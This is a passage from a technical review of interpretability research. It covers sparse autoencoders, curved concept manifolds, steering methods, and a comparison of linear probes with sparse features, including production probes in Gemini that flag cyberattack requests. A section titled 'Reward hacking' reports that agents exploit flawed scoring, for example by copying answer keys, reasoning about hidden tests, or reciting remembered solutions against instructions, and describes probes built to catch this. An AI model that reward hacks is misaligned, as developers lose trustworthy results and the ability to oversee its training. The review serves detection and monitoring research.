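To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They tested concepts including colours, ages, temperatures, weekdays and years. Averaged over concepts and autoencoders, reconstruction of a concept's manifold kept improving as they selected more features, until the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds instead of capturing them compactly.

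The features for years show how such a code can work. Most of the autoencoders learned features for the decade and features for the last digit of the year. With twenty decade features and ten last-digit features, two active features would be enough to identify any of 200 years. A last-digit feature fires in years that are spread along the timeline, such as 1954, 1964 and 1974, but it could still cover one side of the helix on which the years appear to lie, if the helix turns once per decade.

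### Finding the features that belong together

If many features cover one manifold, researchers need a way to find the whole group. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar decoder vectors, which worked for weekdays in GPT-2. But this method can miss features that belong together, because features that span a plane can be perpendicular, and features for opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features according to whether they tend to fire together or exclude each other.

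They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ fires on a token and to −1 if it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(h \cdot s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top J s\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the list of all the $s_i$, and $J$ is a symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relationship between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other. Couplings within a group should therefore be positive under compact capture, negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. An algorithm then groups features with strong couplings of either sign, and a final check identifies groups whose activity has few dimensions.

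Couplings can separate direct relationships from indirect ones, which ordinary correlations can't. Suppose features A and B have a coupling of 1, as do B and C, while A and C have none, and every $h_i$ is zero. The correlation between A and C is still 0.58, because both tend to fire with B.

Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping features on only nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while decoder similarity and ordinary correlation did not. A simpler measure, how often one feature fires when another does, also worked well. They then applied the full Ising procedure to a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama. It recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one they had not looked for, concerning the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

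Features with mixed selectivity make grouping unreliable. For example, a feature that responds to parts of both the temperature and colour manifolds can link two groups that should be separate. Dilution, apparently the usual case in real models, also produces the mixed couplings that are hardest to group. It is also hard to show that rare features exclude each other. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would coincide on average only once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of exclusion. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as a workaround until researchers have tools for finding manifolds directly.

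In an independent test, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried several methods of grouping autoencoder features in vision models, including an Ising-style one, without much success. They also built synthetic data from 64 curved manifolds and 64 straight ones. Single autoencoder features recovered a manifold's contribution with an average $R^2$ of 0.36, and two grouping methods raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When the concepts tended to occur together, the first method's score fell to 0.41. The second method, which uses partial correlations to account for the other features, fell only to 0.59.

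*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which, like Dalili and Mahdavi's design, activates small blocks of decoder vectors instead of single ones. In the paper's own synthetic test, it recovered manifolds with an $R^2$ of 0.93–0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder. Jerpelea and Ananthram got 0.77 with the featurizer, whether or not the concepts tended to occur together. They also found that it split some manifolds between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as manifolds.

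### Steering along the curve

Curvature also matters for steering. Suppose we want to move an activation gradually from Monday to Thursday on a weekday circle with a radius of 1. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where the activation carries little information about the day. The midpoint of the arc is still 1 from the centre and lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

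In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either this curve or the straight line between the two averages.

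They also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, the distance is $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero if they are identical. The table gives the total along the path. It also shows how well distances between activations, measured along each route, correlate with distances between outputs:

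| Task | Distance from ordinary outputs, straight / curved | Correlation with output distances, straight / curved |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 / 0.36 | 0.53 / 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 / 2.42 | 0.71 / 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 / 5.21 | 0.36 / 0.999 |

Steering along the curve reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average, and probability moved in order through the days between the two endpoints. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

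The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a sequence of ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is useful evidence because the search didn't require the paths to stay on the curve.

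Both routes start and end at the same activations, so the curve is better only at the intermediate steps, and someone who only wants the model to say "Thursday" may not need it. The distance measure somewhat favours the curve, because the curve passes through the average activations for the intermediate answers, and the ordinary outputs for those answers define the target.

The method also requires labelled examples and a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it mostly on simple concepts that were the answers themselves, and they looked only at the next token. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order. This version reached the target answer on all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark, but they report more natural paths than the baselines only for tasks with fewer possible outputs.

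### Structure that builds up over a text

Standard autoencoders encode each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that their training objective implicitly assumes that features at different positions are independent and that each position needs about the same number of them. Real activations don't fit these assumptions. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the 500 activations before it. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 random vectors would account for only about 22%. The activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text.

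Lubana and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder has no more active features than the data has dimensions around some point, it must use different sets of features for some neighbouring points, even if it reconstructs them well. A fixed limit on active features could therefore break up a manifold as context accumulates. Here the problem is too few active features, whereas the synthetic experiments of Bhalla and colleagues link dilution to too many. Both could be right, because the same limit may be too high for a token early in a text and too low for a later one.

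Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at position $t$ into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from the preceding context, and a standard sparse autoencoder encodes what is left as the novel code $z_{n,t}$. The two codes share the dictionary $D$. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard autoencoders. The predictable code's similarity to the slowly changing part of the activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard autoencoders.

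In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable code grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the standard autoencoders' codes followed the misleading one. In another test, the model's input was a random walk over nine words arranged in an invented graph. Replacing the predictable code with the one for another word changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed such edits.

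The predictable code is not sparse, so it doesn't provide a short list of active concepts to name. On its own, it explained 11–17% of the variance, compared with 64–66% for the novel code. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best in the middle layers and that they still assume the novel parts are independent over time.

### How much do curves explain?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved representations account for several failures of sparse autoencoders, including unstable features, unreliable steering and misleading descriptions. The evidence is best for instability. When they compared different autoencoders, the decoder vectors matched poorly, but the features' activations on any one manifold represented its points very similarly. This fits the finding that unstable features tend to share a subspace. However, many unstable features in GPT-2 responded to surface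 details such as particular substrings, which have no obvious curve.

The line-break study supports the point about descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart clearly only after testing them on text with known line widths. The argument about steering has less support. Pushing an activation along one local feature would eventually move it off a curved manifold, but the steering experiments moved between average activations and did not test single autoencoder features.

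Other failures occur without curves. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with straight directions alone, and BatchTopK missed almost all the straight directions in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues. Training methods that handle curves better might not fix these failures.

Researchers have also not settled whether these structures are manifolds in the mathematical sense, which requires smoothness. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", and adopt the strict definition as a working assumption. Seven weekday averages are weak evidence of smoothness, because a smooth curve can be fitted through them whatever the model does in between. The 150 character counts are better evidence because they leave much smaller gaps, and so are phrases such as "very late on Monday", which fall between two days.

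## Detecting a known concept: probes and sparse features compared

A researcher with some labelled examples of a concept can train a probe to flag new texts that contain it. A dense probe is an ordinary linear probe with a weight for every coordinate of the activation. The alternative is to run the activation through a sparse autoencoder and train the probe on only a few of the resulting features.

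The argument for using sparse features is that they should reduce overfitting. If the dictionary already has a feature for the concept, training only has to find it. A dense probe has to learn thousands of weights, some of which may fit accidents of the training examples. Features should therefore help most when examples are scarce, some labels are wrong, or the new texts differ from the training texts.

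One reason to doubt this is that an autoencoder loses part of the activation, and the lost part may contain something useful. Another is that picking the right features from a few examples is error-prone. Suppose each of 16,000 features fires on a tenth of all texts, independently of the concept and of one another. With three positive and three negative examples, about 12 features will fire on every positive and no negative by chance. With six of each, the expected number falls below 0.01.

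### 113 datasets and a quiver of arrows

In the broadest test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, deliberately including hard ones. The tasks include telling whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

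For each task, the researchers took the activation at the last token and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average values differed between positive and negative examples. They kept the top 16 or 128 features and fitted a logistic regression to them. Five baselines used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

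The comparison imitates a practitioner deciding whether to add SAE probes to a "quiver" of baseline methods. The practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, then measures only that method on the test set. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.86 in validation and 0.84 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.87 and 0.83. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe, lowering the test result from 0.84 to 0.83. Comparing the two test scores directly on each task and keeping the higher one would hide such losses and count every lucky win as a gain. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say that this direct comparison first made SAE probes seem to win on some very noisy datasets.

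| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Picked for 14 of 113 tasks, slightly lower average AUROC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
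| Shifted data | Test texts altered, for example by translation (8 tasks) | Often worse than logistic regression |

Under label noise and shift, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead of using the quiver. In the other difficult conditions, SAE probes did best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but on average they didn't help.

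In one of the shifted tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature responds mainly to the English phrase and did not activate on the French one, so it barely represents the concept of a living room.

The researchers also tried to improve the probes' performance on shifted data by using the features' descriptions. A language model ranked the eight features in a probe by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, a small part of the drop caused by the shift. Irrelevant features were therefore not the main reason for the failure.

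### Insights that a plain probe could also find

An SAE probe might still be useful because a person can interpret the features it relies on. Kantamneni and colleagues found two promising examples. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature kept firing on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and their vote differed from a quarter of the labels. In a second dataset, of human and ChatGPT text, a feature that fires on full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

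Ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. Its disagreements with the grammar labels pointed to mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran the probe trained on the other dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its scores were highest on punctuation.

On the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Since the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Kantamneni and Engels add that features made the problems much easier to find in practice, because websites such as Neuronpedia already described the features. They also suspect that a plain probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest cue in the data.

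A third apparent advantage of SAE probes mostly disappeared when the baseline could also read every token. Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly beat dense ones on a biology task when each feature's score was its maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues scored features this way, SAE probes won on 19.6% of the tasks tested, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes read only the last token, but the baseline was still limited to the last token. Letting the baseline use all the tokens, through an attention probe, reduced the figure to 8.7%.

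### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a negative result on recognising requests with harmful intent, a task that matters more in practice. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included unfamiliar wordings and some harmless requests that looked harmful.

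Dense probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations. SAE probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts and came close to the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's from familiar to unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected dense probes to do better on familiar data and sparse probes to hold up better on unfamiliar data.

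Part of the cause was information missing from the dictionary, since even a dense probe did slightly worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation. The comparison was also unfair to the autoencoders in one way. While inspecting their features, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They cleaned up the data before the final comparison, which protected the dense probe from a shortcut it might otherwise have learned.

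This result was one reason the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. The researchers say it would not have been enough by itself, and they also cite failures on other tasks and problems such as absorption.

### What the failures count against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that such experiments hardly test autoencoders. He thinks they test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even with a perfect dictionary. He thinks a fairer test would let a person use the feature descriptions to decide which features a classifier may rely on. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind study, answered that the size of the gap still matters. He would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close, but he said a clear gap suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept.

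The model may also have no single concept that matches the label. "Harmful intent" in a benchmark reflects its makers' judgement, and the model might classify requests differently. A dense probe can approximate the benchmark's concept by combining many of the model's own, while a probe limited to one feature can only use whichever feature in the dictionary fits best. One commenter on the DeepMind post proposed avoiding this problem by predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

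The choice of layer is another weakness. The main comparisons used one layer per model, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose theirs because the baselines did best there. A concept that takes one feature at some layer might be spread over dozens at another, where a dense probe can still use all the information but a probe with 16 features can't. Testing each method at its own best layer would be fairer.

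Finally, all these experiments start with a concept and labels for it, which is the situation supervised probes are designed for. The results provide very little evidence about whether autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Retests in 2026

Newer autoencoders have not clearly changed the result. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced a design that applies a learned linear transformation to the activation and then uses the same vector to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. At two layers of Gemma-2-2B, it beat older autoencoders on the 36 classification tasks in SAEBench. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, the improvement was marginal, and at one of the layers an existing Matryoshka autoencoder did better. The paper also reports that the design beat the raw activations on SAEBench, but the probe on those activations could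 use at most 32 of their 2,304 coordinates, whereas the dense probe that beat earlier autoencoders could use every coordinate.

Small improvements are also hard to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the common tests, partly by repeating them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. A version of the 113-task test was the most reliable, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of one design.

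Synthetic data can show whether the gap arises only because people label concepts that the model doesn't have. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), every label is a true feature by construction. Dense probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. A mismatch between human and model concepts can't explain that gap. But the probes had plenty of labelled data, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare when labels are scarce.

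In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated activations in superposition and tested probes on combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. A dense probe can fail on these combinations if it relies on a concept that always accompanied the labelled one in training, as the truth probe relied on familiarity. An algorithm that was given the true dictionary and searched for the best sparse code for each activation separately was about 97% accurate on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. So sparsity can help a classifier generalise if the dictionary is right, at least in simulation.

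The autoencoders learned dictionaries in which many vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions, and running the better search algorithm on the same dictionaries did not make up for these errors. A dictionary learned with the search algorithm from the start beat dense probes in simulations with up to 500 concepts (92% against 83%) but did worse than them with thousands.

They then tried the method on eight text classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 94.63% for a TopK autoencoder, 95.62% for a dense probe and 95.79% for the search method. These tests used familiar kinds of text, so they don't show whether the advantage on new combinations also appears in a real model.

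In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, adding large numbers of synthetic examples made the spam probes worse on average but kept improving the SAE probes, which is one hint in favour of sparse features. The benefit of their main method, adding many negative examples, did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. With one to ten positive examples, it raised AUROC on text messages by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.1 percentage points.

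### Probes on a production model

The DeepMind team was impressed by how well dense probes worked and suggested using them for monitoring that takes little compute. The work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has since informed probes that run in the user-facing version of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because legitimate security work often looks similar.

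Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Checking every request with a second language model might double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and costs over 10,000 times less than a language-model classifier.

The main difficulty was that real inputs differ from training data. The researchers trained the probes below without any long inputs, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens:

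| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short inputs | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | Attacks missed, several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
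| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

Averaging causes the first failure. Suppose 20 tokens in a prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, but in one of 100,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. The probe in the third row takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so prompt length matters much less.

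Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a long text offers more chances for a false alarm. If each of 100,000 windows in a harmless text had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of setting off the probe, 63% of such texts would set it off. One design that relied on maxima flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute.

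In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower weighted errors than any probe, although the text says at one point that the best probe beat all the language models. Elsewhere the paper uses the word "comparable", which is fairer given the wide error bars. The paper also acknowledges that its methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### One case in ten thousand

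The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That may seem backwards, but attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are positive, and a probe catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one in 10,000 inputs is an attack, only about 1% of the alarms from a probe with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate will be right. In a million inputs, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

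AUROC does not show this problem. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, this probe has an AUROC of 0.9995. Benchmarks with equal numbers of positives and negatives don't show the problem either, because 99% of the probe's alarms on them would be correct.

A cascade reduces false alarms by running a second classifier, which is slower and needs more compute, on only the inputs the probe flags. In the example, that is 10,098 inputs, about 1% of the total. If the second classifier were as accurate as the probe and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 98 attacks and 100 false alarms, so about half the remaining alarms would be correct. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, so the gain would probably be smaller.

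The Gemini paper's cascade uses the probe's result when the probe's score is very high or very low and sends the remaining inputs to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars of most settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the reduction in error.

### Reward hacking

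A model reward hacks when it exploits flaws in how a task is scored, such as by copying an answer key instead of solving the problem. Reward hacking is far more common than one case in 10,000. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks for AI agents. The paper counts it broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered solution after being told to work independently.

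Goodfire built a detector by computing a mean difference from simple synthetic examples of code. The passages of ordinary internet text that scored highest along this direction were about cheating and gaming a metric. One described processors designed to do well on speed tests rather than in real use. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't just reflect a quirk of the code examples, though top-scoring passages can make a direction look more specific than it is. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "know" what they are doing, because a signal can be readable without affecting the behaviour.

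According to Goodfire, its probes work well on data outside their training set and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire also argues that having a second model judge every run is too slow and expensive. With a probe, developers could stop a run while the agent is hacking, or find the broken tasks that encourage hacking and fix them before training continues.

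Hacking is common, so detecting it is easier than finding attacks among ordinary requests. If half of all runs involve hacking, 90% of alarms are correct even for a probe with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. But if the repairs work and hacking falls to one run in 1,000, only 9% of alarms are correct, even with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

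## Steering toward a concept: the forms compared

To compare steering methods fairly, researchers have to apply each one to the same model and concepts, then judge the resulting text. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that does this and also tests how well each method detects the concepts.

AxBench uses the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope features, such as "terms related to apple trees". Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are GPT-4o-mini's answers to ordinary instructions, written to include the concept, and half are the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions. The detection test also includes misleading texts that use a related word in another sense.

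To test steering, the researchers had the model answer ten new instructions at 14 strengths. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The answers to five instructions determined the best strength for that concept, and the answers to the other five provided the score, which is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

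$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples in *Steering LLMs?*. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2, 0 and 1, for a score of 0, although the ordinary average is 1. A method therefore scores well only if some steering strength brings in the concept without taking the answer off topic.

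### Good detectors that barely steer

These are the main results, averaged over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

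For steering by prompting, a prompt about the concept, written by a language model, goes before the instruction. For detection, a language model reads the text, so that score doesn't involve Gemma's activations. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights.

Detection scores evidently don't predict steering performance well. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The mean difference detected concepts as well as the probe did and steered more than twice as well, as the earlier distinction between filters and patterns would suggest. Using labels to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but not steering.

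The detection task was also fairly easy. A bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of the concepts. A vector can pick out words associated with a concept without having much influence on what the model writes.

The SAE features had a disadvantage because their automatic descriptions could be wrong. A mean difference is computed from examples written to fit the description, so it can match the description even when that description is wrong for the SAE feature, which was fixed before anyone described it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

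### One vector trained for both jobs

ReFT-r1, or rank-1 representation fine-tuning, was the benchmark's own new method. It trains one vector $w$ to detect and to steer. The reading at token $i$ is $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i)$. During training, the method adds $w$ to every activation, with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ highest readings in the text:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

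If four tokens have readings of 4, 2, 1 and 0, and $k$ is 2, the method adds $3w$ to every activation, because 3 is the mean of the top two readings. Training adjusts $w$ to make answers that contain the concept more probable. It also penalises readings outside the top $k$, such as the 1 in this example. So $w$ has to respond to text about the concept and also push the model towards writing about it.

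ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as a probe, and its steering score was more than five times the probe's. One vector can thus detect a concept and steer toward it reasonably well if it is trained for both. ReFT-r1 steered nearly as well as prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but much worse at layer 31 of the larger one (0.401 against 1.072).

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

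*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench often used the wrong SAE features, because the text that activates a feature may have little to do with what the feature makes the model write.

Their method applies the logit lens to a feature's decoder vector and keeps the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they boost the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

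$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{boosted}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

If the boost raises "hair" from almost no probability to 0.8 and the top rank, the output score is about 0.8.

Few features in the Gemma 2 models scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Steering with a layer-22 feature that had a high output score led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had a high input score but an output score near zero. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary".

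Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered scores with AxBench's original scores of 0.191 and 0.140 rather than with their own unfiltered scores.

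Differences in scoring may explain the rest. They used a different judge model and averaged each rating over several answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean for each answer is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

The filter also removes the concepts whose features it rejects, while the published scores for other methods include all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept can't replace it with an easier one.

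Two later papers, both from 2026, refine the choice of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering. Features close to a probe's direction can work about as well, so it may help to include several pieces of a split feature. *Look Before You Steer* finds that, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the selected features at layer 20 did not respond sufficiently at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. Late layers may have more output features, but steering there can require greater strength.

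### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each feature-tag pair, they checked whether the feature fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely did so in other posts.

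The researchers scored how well each feature matched a tag using an F1 score adjusted as if every tag appeared on one post in 1,000. If a tag appears on 1% of posts, each false positive counts as about ten. For such a tag, a feature that finds 60 of 100 tagged posts and wrongly flags 5 others has an ordinary F1 of 0.73 but an adjusted F1 of 0.57. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

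They tested 20 strengths for each feature and chose the best by cross-validation on 20 instructions. AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, though from only five instructions. The paper mistakenly describes AxBench as using one strength for all features and presents its own method as a change from that.

On Gemma-2-9B, features for several of the 11 forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, but not as well as prompting. Their concept ratings were nearly as high as those for prompting, so most of the gap must come from relevance and fluency. The same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

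The two studies selected concepts in ways that favour opposite conclusions. AxBench sampled automatic descriptions, so the autoencoder lost points whenever a description was wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that the autoencoder represented best, which left out concepts missing from its dictionary. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests the tags were easier. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench instead of training it on the tags.

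The rebuttal therefore shows that some SAE features steer well when they have the right labels, but not that autoencoders match LoRA on concepts in general. A better test would use concepts chosen without reference to the autoencoder, run every method on all of them, and count a missing feature as a failure.

In a further experiment, the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their automatic descriptions. AxBench's scores were evidently low partly because some of its features were poor choices for steering, regardless of how they were labeled.

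### Mean differences and sparse features, combined and compared

Researchers can also use an autoencoder to adjust a mean difference. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode examples with and without a concept and select the $k$ features that best distinguish them. They multiply these features' activations by a factor $m$, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error. Computing the mean difference from these altered activations gives

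$$\Delta\mu' = \Delta\mu + (m-1)\sum_{j \in K} \Delta a_j\, d_j$$

where $K$ is the set of selected features, $\Delta a_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average activation between the two groups, and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. The formula shows that the method doesn't remove noise from the mean difference. It adds a large amount of the selected features, so that the noise makes up a smaller share of the vector.

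Zhao and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with six concepts, including sycophancy and political speech. They measured the gain from steering by counting how many more outputs went in the desired direction with it than without it. Amplifying a selected set of features raised the average gain from 19% to 26% of prompts for the mean difference and from 10% to 19% for a probe. Amplifying features outside that set generally made steering worse.

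Each concept had only 50 test prompts, and the smallest improvement was one prompt. The researchers also tried up to 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$. Ordinary vectors don't have these settings, so part of the improvement may come from the wider search.

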